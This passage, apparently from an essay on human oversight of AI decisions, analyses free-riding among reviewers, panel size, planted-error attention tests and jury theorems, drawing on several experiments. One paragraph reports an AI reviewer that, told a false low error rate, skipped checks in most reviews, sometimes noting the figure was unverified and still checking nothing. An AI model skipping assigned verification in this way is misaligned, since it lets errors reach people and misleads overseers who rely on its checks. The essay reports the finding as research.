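| 5 | 69% | 0.037 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.053 |

With up to three reviewers, the engineer's calculation is exactly right, because each person still has enough reason to read in case the others miss something. From the fourth reviewer on, free-riding outweighs the benefit of adding a reviewer. Ten reviewers miss about twice as many errors as three, though far fewer than a single reviewer does. If all ten read every file and their misses were independent, they would miss about six errors in a million.

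A panel of any size does better than a single reviewer here. M is 0.09 in a pair. It is lower in every larger panel, because it stays below c/(deL), which is 0.071, once reviewers start to skip files. With these costs, a second reviewer does harm only if the detection rate is above about 99.7%. The finding that a second checker does harm therefore depends on checks being almost perfect, unless the cost of a check is high compared with the loss it prevents. At a detection rate of 70%, a second reviewer does harm once a check costs more than 38% of eL.

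A more accurate AI lowers eL and so brings that point closer. Keep c at 5 and d at 70%, and let L be 1,000, so that the table above corresponds to an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. The undetected error rates are:

| AI's error rate | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.90% | 0.27% | 0.53% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.45% | 0.27% | 0.58% |
| 2% | 0.60% | 0.26% | 0.43% | 0.64% |
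| 1% | 0.30% | 0.51% | 0.60% | 0.69% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The best panel has three people when the AI is wrong 5% or 10% of the time, two at 2%, and one at 1%. If an agency keeps three reviewers while its AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, its undetected errors more than double. If it adjusts the panel each time, the undetected error rate stays between 0.26% and 0.30% as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, so the agency needs fewer reviewers but has almost no reduction in undetected errors.

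In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and the instructions included a warning that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they still rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

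The detection rate may be higher than 39%, because that figure includes people who barely looked. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But a rate of around 40% would favour larger panels. With the costs from the example where eL is 100, everyone would read every file in panels of up to five, and five would be the best size, with M at 0.078.

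The study also gives a reason to doubt that reviewers' misses are independent. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. If half of an AI's errors were as easy to spot as the defects in the first task and half were as hard as those in the second, two reviewers who both read every file would miss 45% of errors, compared with 34% if every error were equally hard to spot. Nearly all the extra misses are on hard errors, where another reviewer helps least.

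The detection rate may also depend on the error rate. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and combining their answers by majority vote raised that share. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. If the same thing happens when people look for rare AI errors, a more accurate AI lowers both the error rate e and the detection rate d, and both changes reduce the reason to check.

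### Effort that only sometimes succeeds

A reviewer may be able to choose how long to spend on a file, not just whether to read it. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* models this kind of choice with voters who each decide how hard to look for a fact, such as whether a politician is corrupt. More effort makes a voter more likely to find the fact but doesn't guarantee it, and anyone who finds it tells everyone they are connected to. Reviewers are in a similar position if one person's discovery of an error is enough to stop a decision.

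As the network grows, each voter searches less hard. The effect on how often voters find the fact depends on the ratio between the chance that a little more effort will reveal it to someone who has not yet found it and the cost of that effort. Larger networks find the fact more often if this ratio falls as the search goes on, and less often if it rises.

The ratio falls for facts that people tend to find quickly or not at all. One example might be a benefit decision that contradicts the first page of the file. A larger panel would be more likely to catch this error, even though each person reads less. The ratio rises for facts that usually take a long time to find, such as a mistake that becomes visible only after a reviewer has reconstructed years of medical history. A larger panel would be more likely to miss this mistake, because more people would give up before they could see it.

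Lijo's search model lies exactly between the two. In it, every minute of reading has the same chance of revealing an error that is still hidden. If several reviewers each bear the full loss, they stop when another minute is no longer worth it, which happens at the same total reading time for any number of reviewers. Ten people together read for as long as one would alone, and they miss the same share of errors. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. If the AI makes errors in more than about 0.85% of drafts, about 0.85% still go out with an error, regardless of the AI's exact accuracy or the number of reviewers.

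The volunteer's dilemma is an extreme case of late success, because effort achieves nothing until it reaches c and then always works. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* considers what happens if this jump is slightly less abrupt, perhaps because it takes effort to remember to contribute or to avoid a careless mistake. A larger group may then succeed more or less often. This could explain why experiments typically do not find the predicted fall in success as groups grow, although it does not show that careless mistakes are the reason.

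### When the panel shares the blame

So far, each reviewer has lost the full L when an error gets through. If n reviewers instead divide a fixed expected loss B equally, as in the earlier example of shared blame, c/b becomes cn/B. With perfect checks, the chance that nobody checks is then

P0 = (cn/B)^(n/(n−1))

If c/B is 0.1, the probability that nobody reads the decision (P0) is 0.04 with two reviewers, 0.42 with five and 1 with ten. Nobody reads it once there are at least B/c reviewers. This threshold is lower for a more accurate AI because B is proportional to the error rate, e. If checking stops at ten reviewers when the error rate is 10%, it stops at five when the rate is 5% and at two when it is 2%.

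Sharing the loss also removes most of the protection that imperfect checks gave to large panels. Take the earlier example, with c at 5, a detection rate of 70% and an expected loss of 100, but let the panel split that loss:

| Reviewers | M if each bears the whole loss | M if they split it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.36 |
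| 10 | 0.053 | 0.69 |

A panel of two reviewers now works best, and a panel of six does worse than a single reviewer. An agency that wants a large panel should therefore care a great deal about whether each member is held fully responsible for an error. Ten signatures on a decision provide little assurance if everyone understands that no individual will be blamed.

Even a lone reviewer usually bears only a small part of the harm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The institution gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does. The worker's best choice can therefore leave the institution worse off than before it had the AI, because the worker hands over tasks they used to do properly and doesn't check the results enough.

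In this model, a worker who is only slightly worse at checking than another may not check at all, which resembles the sudden switch in Lijo's experiment. A more capable AI can make the problem worse by leading more of the people who are poor at checking to stop working by hand. This happens even when a worker has no colleagues, so an agency that sees checking decline after an AI upgrade cannot assume that free-riding is the cause.

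Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases both with and without an AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this as a demonstration of how to fit the model, and 38 cases would be too few to test it.

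### Paying reviewers to look

An agency could pay reviewers when the final decision is right, but a reviewer who does nothing would then be paid whenever the AI is right. Yin, Su and Li (2026) studied this problem in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* for a single reviewer who chooses how much effort to make. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected pay needed to keep effort above a given level grows at least as fast as 1/e. An AI that makes a tenth as many errors therefore requires about ten times the pay. Similarly, in the simpler game, a lone reviewer reads a file only if L is greater than c/e.

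More complicated pay rules do not remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that rewards only accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, although it may grow more slowly than 1/e. Their proof covers random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. In earlier work summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon concluded that a company might reasonably choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged, or use AI without human review and accept occasional failures.

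Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation force the AI to give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks and pay a bonus to the reviewer who corrects it. These planted errors serve as attention tests, because the organisation knows the correct answer and can tell whether a particular reviewer checked. A reviewer's incentive to check then depends on how often the organisation plants errors and how large the bonus is, so it no longer disappears as the AI improves.

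Another advantage of the bonus in a panel is that a colleague who reads the same file does not reduce it, provided that each reviewer earns it for their own answer. If 5% of files contain a planted error that a careful reader always spots, and catching one earns the equivalent of more than 20 hours' work, the average bonus per file is worth more than the hour spent reading it. Reviewers then have no reason to free-ride, whatever the others do. If the panel shares one bonus for catching the error, they face the original dilemma again.

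Planted errors work only if reviewers cannot tell that they are planted. The AI's own past mistakes are harder to identify as planted than invented ones, but the organisation needs a supply of them. Planting errors may also help reviewers notice real ones. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the ordinary images at 20% and changed only the share in the images that gave workers feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the feedback images showed one than when 20% did.

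### What reviewers believe about the AI

Reviewers act on the error rate they believe in, which may be far from the true one. Suppose two reviewers make perfect checks, with c at 1 and L at 100. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but both think it is wrong 2% of the time, each skips half the files, and 2.5% of decisions are undetected errors. That rate would be 0.1% if they knew the truth. Overestimating the error rate helps everyone except the reviewers. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and nobody tells them, they keep skipping one file in ten, and only 0.02% of decisions are undetected errors. A better AI therefore has its perverse effect only as reviewers learn that it has improved.

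Lijo's experiment tested misplaced trust by telling the AI reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong, when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. When given the true rate, it checked every time and no errors got through. A warning to treat the stated figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

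People seem to estimate the error rate partly from what has just happened. Dissanayake and colleagues included some tasks with an obvious failure, which the automatic checks reported. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task straight after one of these, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The drop suggests that vigilance fades quickly, though its size is very uncertain because the second figure comes from only six people. Two reviewers who have seen different recent failures may hold quite different beliefs about the same AI, whereas the symmetric equilibrium requires them to agree.

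In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), such misperceptions partly determine whether a more capable AI improves joint performance. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that a single worker who overestimates the AI checks too little and hands over too much, while one who underestimates it does more by hand and misses some of the benefit.

The burden of a check also depends on the reviewer's workload. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) points out that time spent on one AI output delays everything else waiting for the same reviewer. In the paper's model, the reviewer glances at each draft, judges how risky it looks, and checks only those above a threshold. The threshold rises as the reviewer's time becomes more valuable and falls as errors become more harmful or checking becomes more effective. In one example, a higher share of risky drafts creates so much work that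 the threshold rises from a risk of about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer then accepts some drafts without a check that they would have checked under a lighter workload.

Assigning more people to each decision can create this kind of congestion. If an agency with ten reviewers receives 100 files a day, each reviewer gets ten files when files are assigned to one person and twenty when they are assigned to pairs. If the fuller queue makes an hour of reading 50% more burdensome, a pair whose members were already skipping some files at random will leave more than twice as many unread.

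## Two people monitoring the same automated process

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that each member of a pair will check less often than someone working alone, and that the two together will leave more unchecked than one person would. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have tested both predictions on people who monitored a simulated chemical plant.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 participants, nearly all students, did three jobs at once for about 48 minutes. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, worked valves to replace coolant, and monitored an automatic controller. For one reaction chamber after another, the controller displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it was about to take. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on two readings. If they did nothing for five seconds,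 the chamber disappeared. The task fits the volunteer's dilemma well because checking takes effort away from other work and one full check settles whether the diagnosis is right.

Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner and learned that both would monitor the same chambers, though each still had their own arithmetic and valves. The experimenters said they would evaluate only the pair's joint result, so a failure that one partner caught would count for both. A partition hid the partners from each other, and they were not allowed to talk.

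People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 chambers on average, while people with a partner checked 85. This supports the first prediction.

### What a pair leaves unchecked

The second prediction did not hold. Each person in a pair skipped 41% of the chambers. If partners skip independently, both skip the same chamber 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41), which is less than the 22% that one person alone left unchecked. The partners' combined records were slightly better than this estimate:

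| | Share of chambers that nobody checked |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 22% |
| Pair, from the partners' combined records | 13% |
| Pair, if each skips 41% independently | 17% |
| Pair, if each skips only 22% independently | 5% |

The last row shows what a pair would leave unchecked if each person worked as hard as they would alone. The second person could have cut the unchecked share by 17 percentage points but cut it by only 9, so the drop in effort eliminated about half of the possible benefit.

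Even that benefit is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 22% and 13% about 18% of the time. Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person had not made the system more reliable, but their 36 participants included only about nine pairs, too few to rule out a real improvement. The pairs' advantage also shrank almost to nothing during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

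The pairs could do better than people working alone, despite free-riding, because people working alone were far from perfect. In Diekmann's game a lone checker checks everything, so any skipping in a pair is a loss. In this experiment, a pair would have done worse than one person only if each partner had skipped more than 47% of the chambers. In earlier Berlin experiments, people working alone checked almost everything, which is closer to the game. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports one of these, with 46 participants. People with partners again checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures, but the experiment did not compare a pair's combined result with one person's.

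The 2016 experiment measured how often people checked the automation but not how many errors they missed, because the automation never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two experiments that measured both. People with partners checked less often than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. The pair's combined performance was no better than that of one person.

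Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a partner depends on how many failures people find alone. If one person alone finds 80%, each partner finds 60%, and two independent partners together find 84%. If one person alone finds 95%, each partner finds 71%, and the pair finds only 92%. The break-even point is 89%, so adding a second monitor reduces detection when the first would have found more than that alone.

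A third group in the 2018 experiments also worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance. Individually, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and each pair together did better than one person. Expecting individual feedback also reduced the effect of having a partner in the 2013 experiment.

### Free-riding or social loafing

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for what Sagan called social shirking, and define it as working less hard on a task in a team than alone. The definition covers calculated free-riding, but people can also loaf without calculating anything. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. The volunteer's dilemma cannot explain this, since one person's pull does not make another's useless. A common explanation is that people lose motivation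 when nobody can tell who contributed what.

The effect of feedback fits both explanations. Feedback lets others identify each person's contribution, which should restore motivation. It also gives each person something to lose by skipping a check, whatever the partner does, so someone who weighs the consequences should also check more.

The changes over time look more like calculation. Participants believed the automation was reliable but imperfect, and as they saw no failures, they had reason to lower their estimate of the error rate. In the game, a lower estimate makes people in pairs skip more checks but at first doesn't affect a lone checker. This would explain why only people with partners gradually checked less. But boredom could have the same effect if it is easier to give in to when somebody else is watching the controller.

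Matching the figures to the formula does not help either, because some value of c/b would fit almost any skipping rate, and nobody measured c/b separately. A rate of 41% in a pair, for example, implies that c/b is 0.41. Participants received 15 euros or course credit for taking part and lost no money if a chamber went unchecked, so b consisted mainly of their wish to do well. A better test would be to pay people according to the failures they let through, vary the amount, and see whether skipping in pairs changes as the formula predicts.

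Participants' self-reports are also ambiguous. Those with partners reported feeling less sole responsibility for the monitoring than those working alone, but no less motivation. They may not have noticed that they were doing less, or may have preferred not to admit it.

An experiment with a robot gives clearer evidence that people can lapse without choosing to. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half of them saw marks that they believed a robot had made when it inspected the boards first. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session, and then five defects went unmarked. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet both groups uncovered about as much of each image and spent about as long on it. Someone who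 had decided to leave the work to the robot would have finished sooner. These students seem to have carried out a full check while paying less attention, although someone who favors the volunteer's dilemma as an explanation could reply that attention is itself the effort they were saving.

The Berlin data therefore show that people do less when they have a partner, but cannot show how much of the drop is free-riding.

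### When one reviewer goes first

Many organisations have people check a decision one after the other. Suppose Amara reviews each benefit recommendation before Ben does. As before, c is one hour, L is 100 hours and the AI is wrong 5% of the time.

If Ben can see whether Amara really read the file, backward induction predicts what they will do, by working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the earlier ones. Ben gains nothing by rereading a file Amara has read, but if she skipped it, he would rather spend an hour reading it than lose an average of five. Amara knows this, so she skips every file and leaves Ben, the second reviewer, to make the only check. Ben might warn her that he will never read a file she has skipped, but she has no reason to believe him, because once she has skipped it, he would do better to read it.

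This is good for the agency and unfair to Ben. It also depends on checks always finding the error. If reviewers often miss errors and checking takes little effort, it is worthwhile for Ben to read a file even after Amara has, and both read every file.

Usually Ben sees only Amara's signature, which looks the same whether or not she read the file. He therefore learns very little from going second, and the game is almost the same as one in which they choose simultaneously. The only difference is that Amara stops any file in which she finds an error, so the files that reach Ben are slightly less likely than average to contain one.

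Let q₁ be the probability that Amara signs without reading. A signed file is either correct, with probability 1 − e, or wrong and unread by Amara, with probability e × q₁. The chance that a signed file is wrong is therefore

e × q₁ / (1 − e + e × q₁)

Ben is indifferent between reading and skipping when this chance times L equals c, which gives

q₁ = (c/(eL)) × (1 − e)/(1 − c/L)

The first factor is the answer from the simultaneous game, and the second corrects it. With the numbers above, Amara skips 19.2% of files instead of 20%. Ben still skips 20% of the files he receives, because Amara's choice depends on the same comparison as before. The chance that neither reads a file falls from 4% to 3.8%.

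The correction is small because a reviewer in the simultaneous game already allows for the chance that a colleague will catch the error. If Amara skips 20% of files, the wrong decisions she misses make up 1% of all files and 1.04% of the signed ones. Ben's hour is worth slightly more because he never spends it on a file that Amara has already stopped. The correction matters more when errors are common, because she stops more files. At an error rate of 30%, the correction lowers the share of files she skips from 3.3% to 2.4%.

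Amara and Ben could also use the fixed order to decide who reads everything, with a convention such as "the second person reads", but no one can tell from a signature whether they are following it.

### Experiments on double checks

*Sequential Human Redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022, Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied) reports two experiments on checking in sequence, which Cymek (2024) summarises in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants again did three jobs at once. One was quality control of chemical products, which they did alone, as the first of two checkers, or as the second.

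In the blinded experiment, the second checker did not see the first one's ratings. This is in effect the simultaneous game, so both checkers should have done less than people working alone, but neither did.

In the non-blinded experiment, the second checker saw ratings that supposedly came from the first, but the experimenters had scripted them to be highly reliable. Second checkers cut their checking substantially. *Lean back or lean in?* reports that they checked less as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. This is roughly what the game predicts. A "no defect" rating does not prove that the first person checked, but a long record of correct ratings makes it likely, so the second person can save the effort.

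The game explains the first checkers' behavior less well. It predicts that they, rather than the second checkers, would skip checks if they expected the second person to cover for them, but they worked as hard as people working alone. Loafing theory predicts this because first checkers knew that a colleague would see their ratings. The game could explain it only by adding a personal penalty for looking careless. The second checkers also didn't put the effort they saved into the parallel task that was theirs alone, so a shortage of time is probably not why they checked less.

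In both experiments, the pairs checked more products and found more defects than people working alone. Even the large drop among second checkers did not cancel the benefit of having two people.

A colleague's reliability also mattered in an earlier study by Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*, in which people looked for errors in a document. Those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one showed neither effect. Free-riders would behave this way, since a poor first check leaves more errors for the second checker to find. Loafing theory also predicts this.

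Cymek then repeated both designs with a single task. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. Only 10% of the images contained the letter. In the blinded experiment, people working alone found 40% of the targets. First and second inspectors did no worse, and pairs found 71%. Two people searching independently at the 40% rate would together find about 64%.

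The non-blinded experiment used a scripted first inspector who marked every target for the first three-quarters of the session and none after that. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for real first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter, people working alone found 36% of the targets, while pairs found 67%.

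Cymek suggests that people loaf less when no other tasks compete for their attention. Another possible explanation is that the checks differ in reliability. People who know that a single search misses more than half of the targets have a good reason to search again, whereas one full check in the chemical plant was conclusive. This cannot explain why the blinded checkers in the chemical plant did not reduce their effort, which is still the Berlin finding that is hardest to reconcile with the volunteer's dilemma.

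Nurses in many hospitals double-check medication in a similar way. In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), independent double checks improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among those early in their careers. The paper cites social loafing as one drawback of double checks, but a second nurse who checks carefully can also miss an error because she does not recognise it.

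## Jurors who choose whether to pay attention

In the Berlin experiments, one alert person was enough because a fault that either partner caught counted for both. But on a jury that decides by majority vote, the others can outvote the one juror who followed the evidence.

The usual argument for large juries is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest of its kind. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. For example, if each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three jurors is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of thirteen 94%.

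The theorem takes the 70% as given. In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (2003), Kaushik Mukhopadhaya objected that jurors are only that reliable if they pay attention. Paying attention takes effort, and a correct verdict benefits every juror, including those who didn't make that effort. Jurors may therefore pay less attention on a larger jury, and its verdicts may be worse. Bag, Levine and Spencer write in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (2005) that he was answering American judges who had argued that juries of six are inferior to juries of twelve.

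In Mukhopadhaya's model, jurors share what they have learned before they decide. If attention always reveals the truth, one attentive juror can inform the rest, so the jury faces the volunteer's dilemma. *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2016) studies jurors who vote without conferring, as they do in Brazil.

### When a vote matters

In Guha's simplest case, attentive jurors always know the right verdict, and inattentive ones guess, with an even chance of being right. Everyone must vote, and the majority decides. Being attentive takes effort, which lowers a juror's utility by c, a tenth of what a correct verdict is worth to that juror.

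A juror sitting alone pays attention, because doing so raises the chance of a correct verdict from one half to 1, and that gain is worth five times the effort.

On a jury of three, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other two disagree. Economists call such a vote "pivotal". Attention still raises the chance of a correct verdict from one half to 1 when the vote is pivotal, but it achieves nothing otherwise. Jurors will mix between attending and not attending only if

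½ × (probability that the others are evenly split) = c

When c is 0.1, the other two jurors must disagree 20% of the time. If each juror attends with probability a, a juror votes correctly with probability (1 + a)/2 and wrongly with probability (1 − a)/2, so two jurors disagree with probability (1 − a²)/2. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives a = 0.77. In equilibrium, the three jurors cannot all attend every time, because two attentive jurors always agree and the third could then save the effort.

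With two more jurors, making five, each juror has less reason to pay attention. If they all still attended with probability 0.77, any juror's four colleagues would split two against two only 6% of the time. Attending would then gain that juror 0.03, less than the 0.1 it takes in effort. Jurors therefore attend less often, and their extra wrong guesses make ties more common. The attendance probability falls to 0.52, where the other four again split evenly 20% of the time.

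| Jurors | Chance that each attends | Expected number attending | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 0.907 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 2.6 | 0.855 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 2.5 | 0.806 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.624 |

With seventeen jurors, nobody pays attention and the verdict is no better than a coin toss. Even if the other sixteen all guess, they split evenly, making the last vote decisive, slightly less than 20% of the time, so paying attention is never worth the effort. This outcome is worse than in Diekmann's game, where the expected number of checks hardly changes in large groups and some checking always continues.

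*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) identifies the same weakness in majority voting generally, and adds that voters have no reason to consider how their attention benefits everyone else. In the jury of five, when a juror gains 0.1 by paying attention, the five jurors together gain 0.5.

### Juries that divide the work unevenly

Bag and colleagues replied that identical jurors can behave differently. As in Diekmann's game, some can ignore the evidence while the rest behave like a smaller jury. Bag and colleagues found that such arrangements are equilibria in a numerical example where attentive jurors are right 75% of the time and c is 0.1. If jurors always settle on the most accurate of these equilibria, accuracy reaches a maximum at some jury size and then stays level, because further jurors contribute nothing.

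The best jury size depends on what happens when no juror pays attention. Mukhopadhaya gave everyone a payoff of zero in that case, as if the verdict were sure to be wrong. Under this assumption, accuracy in the example is highest with three jurors. If an inattentive jury is instead right half the time, which seems more reasonable, accuracy is highest with one juror.

The jurors do not all favor the most accurate arrangement. Those who ignore the evidence prefer it because they do none of the work, but those who pay attention would rather spread the effort over more people, even though this makes the verdict less accurate.

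Accuracy also stays level only because inattentive jurors in this model abstain. If they have to vote, as in Guha's illustration, their guesses can outweigh the attentive votes. With c at 0.1, it is an equilibrium for two of three jurors or three of five to attend, and the verdict is then always correct. With seven jurors, four attending is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could stop and the verdict would still be right 94% of the time, so only three attend. With nine jurors, three still attend and accuracy falls to 89%. Accuracy is higher than when everyone mixes, but it still falls as the jury grows beyond five.

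Bag and colleagues give another argument for small juries. When they subtract the jurors' total effort from the accuracy of the verdict, a single juror does best in their example. But this measure counts the value of a correct verdict only once, as if it mattered no more to society than to one juror.

Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, counted the benefit to everyone the decision affects. They found that there is a best committee size, but that exceeding it does little harm. No matter how large the committee is, even its worst equilibrium is better than a committee two people smaller than the best size. An organisation that doesn't know the best size might therefore do well to err on the large side.

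This reassuring result requires members to pool their evidence and make the best decision from it, and each additional piece of evidence to lose value quickly in a particular way. Koriyama and Szentes show that the second condition fails when each piece is a yes-or-no signal of equal strength. A second such signal can only agree with the first or create a tie, so it is worthless without a third. The result also doesn't apply to Guha's jurors, because they cast one vote each without pooling their evidence.

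### Norms against shirking

Guha also considered jurors who are more likely to be wrong than right when they don't pay attention, perhaps because the evidence is misleading at first sight. This is closer to the situation of people reviewing an AI system's decisions, who are unlikely to decide at random on a file they haven't read. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who may accept an AI's advice even when they would be more accurate working alone, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right only when the AI is right, and so catches none of its errors.

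If inattentive jurors are wrong 80% of the time and c is still 0.1, a jury of seven has two equilibria in which all jurors randomize with the same probability of attending. In one, each attends with probability 0.70 and the jury is right 94% of the time. In the other, each attends with probability 0.05 and the jury is right 6% of the time. The low-attention equilibrium is possible because a single careful vote rarely changes the verdict when most of the other votes are wrong.

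Guha suggests that social norms determine whether jurors' attention is high or low. Where people look down on shirking, jurors expect one another to pay attention and have reason to do so themselves, and a smaller jury is more accurate. Jurors may settle on low attention where people tolerate shirking, in which case accuracy rises with jury size.

The advice to enlarge a jury of shirkers is weak, though, because going from seven to fifteen jurors raises accuracy in the low-attention equilibrium only from 6% to 14%, while moving the original seven to the high-attention equilibrium would raise it to 94%. The low-attention equilibrium is also unstable. If everyone paid slightly more attention, ties would become more common and attention more worthwhile, pushing the jury towards high attention, whereas if everyone paid slightly less, they would soon stop altogether. Guha offers the role of norms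 as an interpretation of the model and does not test it.

### Buying information in the laboratory

In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) tested the theory on 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer assigned each group a red jar or a blue jar with equal probability, and every member had to vote on which one the group had. Before voting, each student could pay to see the colour of one ball from the jar. In some sessions every ball matched the jar, and in others only seven in ten did. If the majority was right, each member earned 100 points, worth a dollar.

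The groups had 3, 7 or 13 members, and a ball cost 5, 8 or 25 points. Students played 25 rounds with a new random group each time, which made it hard to agree on who should buy. The table gives the results, with the predictions of the symmetric equilibrium in brackets:

| Balls that match the jar | Group size | Cost of a ball | Students who bought | Groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 8 | 82% (83%) | 99% (98%) |
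| All | 7 | 8 | 56% (45%) | 95% (90%) |
| 7 in 10 | 3 | 5 | 70% (100%) | 69% (78%) |
| 7 in 10 | 7 | 5 | 77% (67%) | 82% (77%) |
| 7 in 10 | 3 | 8 | 58% (100%) | 65% (78%) |
| 7 in 10 | 7 | 8 | 51% (0%) | 71% (50%) |
| 7 in 10 | 13 | 8 | 46% (0%) | 76% (50%) |
| 7 in 10 | 3 | 25 | 27% (0%) | 56% (50%) |

The theory predicted behavior well when every ball matched. Students in larger groups bought less, and their groups were right slightly less often, though the drop from 99% to 95% was only marginally significant.

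When balls were unreliable, the theory was wrong about whether students would buy one, which is the question that matters most for the size of a panel. At a cost of 8, it predicts that nobody in a group of seven will buy. Even if the other six all guess, they split evenly only 31% of the time, and in those cases an unreliable ball raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. The ball is therefore worth about 6 points on average, less than it costs. Yet half the students bought one. As groups grew from 3 to 13, the share who bought fell only from 58% to 46%, and accuracy rose from 65% to 76%.

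Students may have bought too much in large groups because some ignored the rest of the group and decided as if they were alone. Someone deciding alone should pay up to 20 points for an unreliable ball. This cannot explain why students in groups of three bought too little at 5 or 8 points, or why some bought at 25. Bhattacharya and colleagues got a better fit from a model in which people dislike risk and make mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them few points.

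The theory's failure may look worse than it is, because most of the predictions for unreliable balls were 0% or 100%. Every mistake then moves the result away from the prediction, whereas mistakes in both directions can cancel out around a prediction of 83%. Random mistakes still matter in practice, because if people sometimes attend when it isn't worthwhile, a larger group collects more information than the equilibrium predicts.

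After each round, students learned how many members of their group had bought a ball. The experimenters added this feedback because students in a pilot without it had bought more balls than the theory predicts. Reviewers who never learn how many colleagues read the file may likewise free-ride less than the main results suggest.

### A majority instead of a single veto

Guha (2017), in *Should Jurors Deliberate?*, compared secret majority voting with discussion in which one attentive juror convinces all the others. When c is 0.1, majority voting is more accurate with three jurors (96.5% against 95.5%) but less accurate with five or more. When c is 0.02, majority voting is more accurate with up to seven jurors. In all these cases the jurors are better off with discussion, because the effort it saves is worth more to them than any accuracy it loses.

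The same comparison applies to a panel reviewing AI decisions, where the alternative to a majority is to let any one reviewer stop a decision. Suppose that reading always reveals an error, reviewers approve whatever they haven't read, and c/b is 0.2. In the best symmetric equilibrium under each rule, a wrong decision passes with these probabilities:

| Reviewers | Any one can stop it | A majority must vote to stop it |
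|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| 7 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| 9 | 0.164 | 0.194 |
| 15 | 0.178 | 0.376 |
| 17 | 0.181 | 1 |

In small panels, the majority rule catches more errors because reviewers can't rely on a single colleague to read the file. With three reviewers, each reads 89% of files under the majority rule, compared with 55% when any one of them can stop a decision. This adds about one reading per file across the panel.

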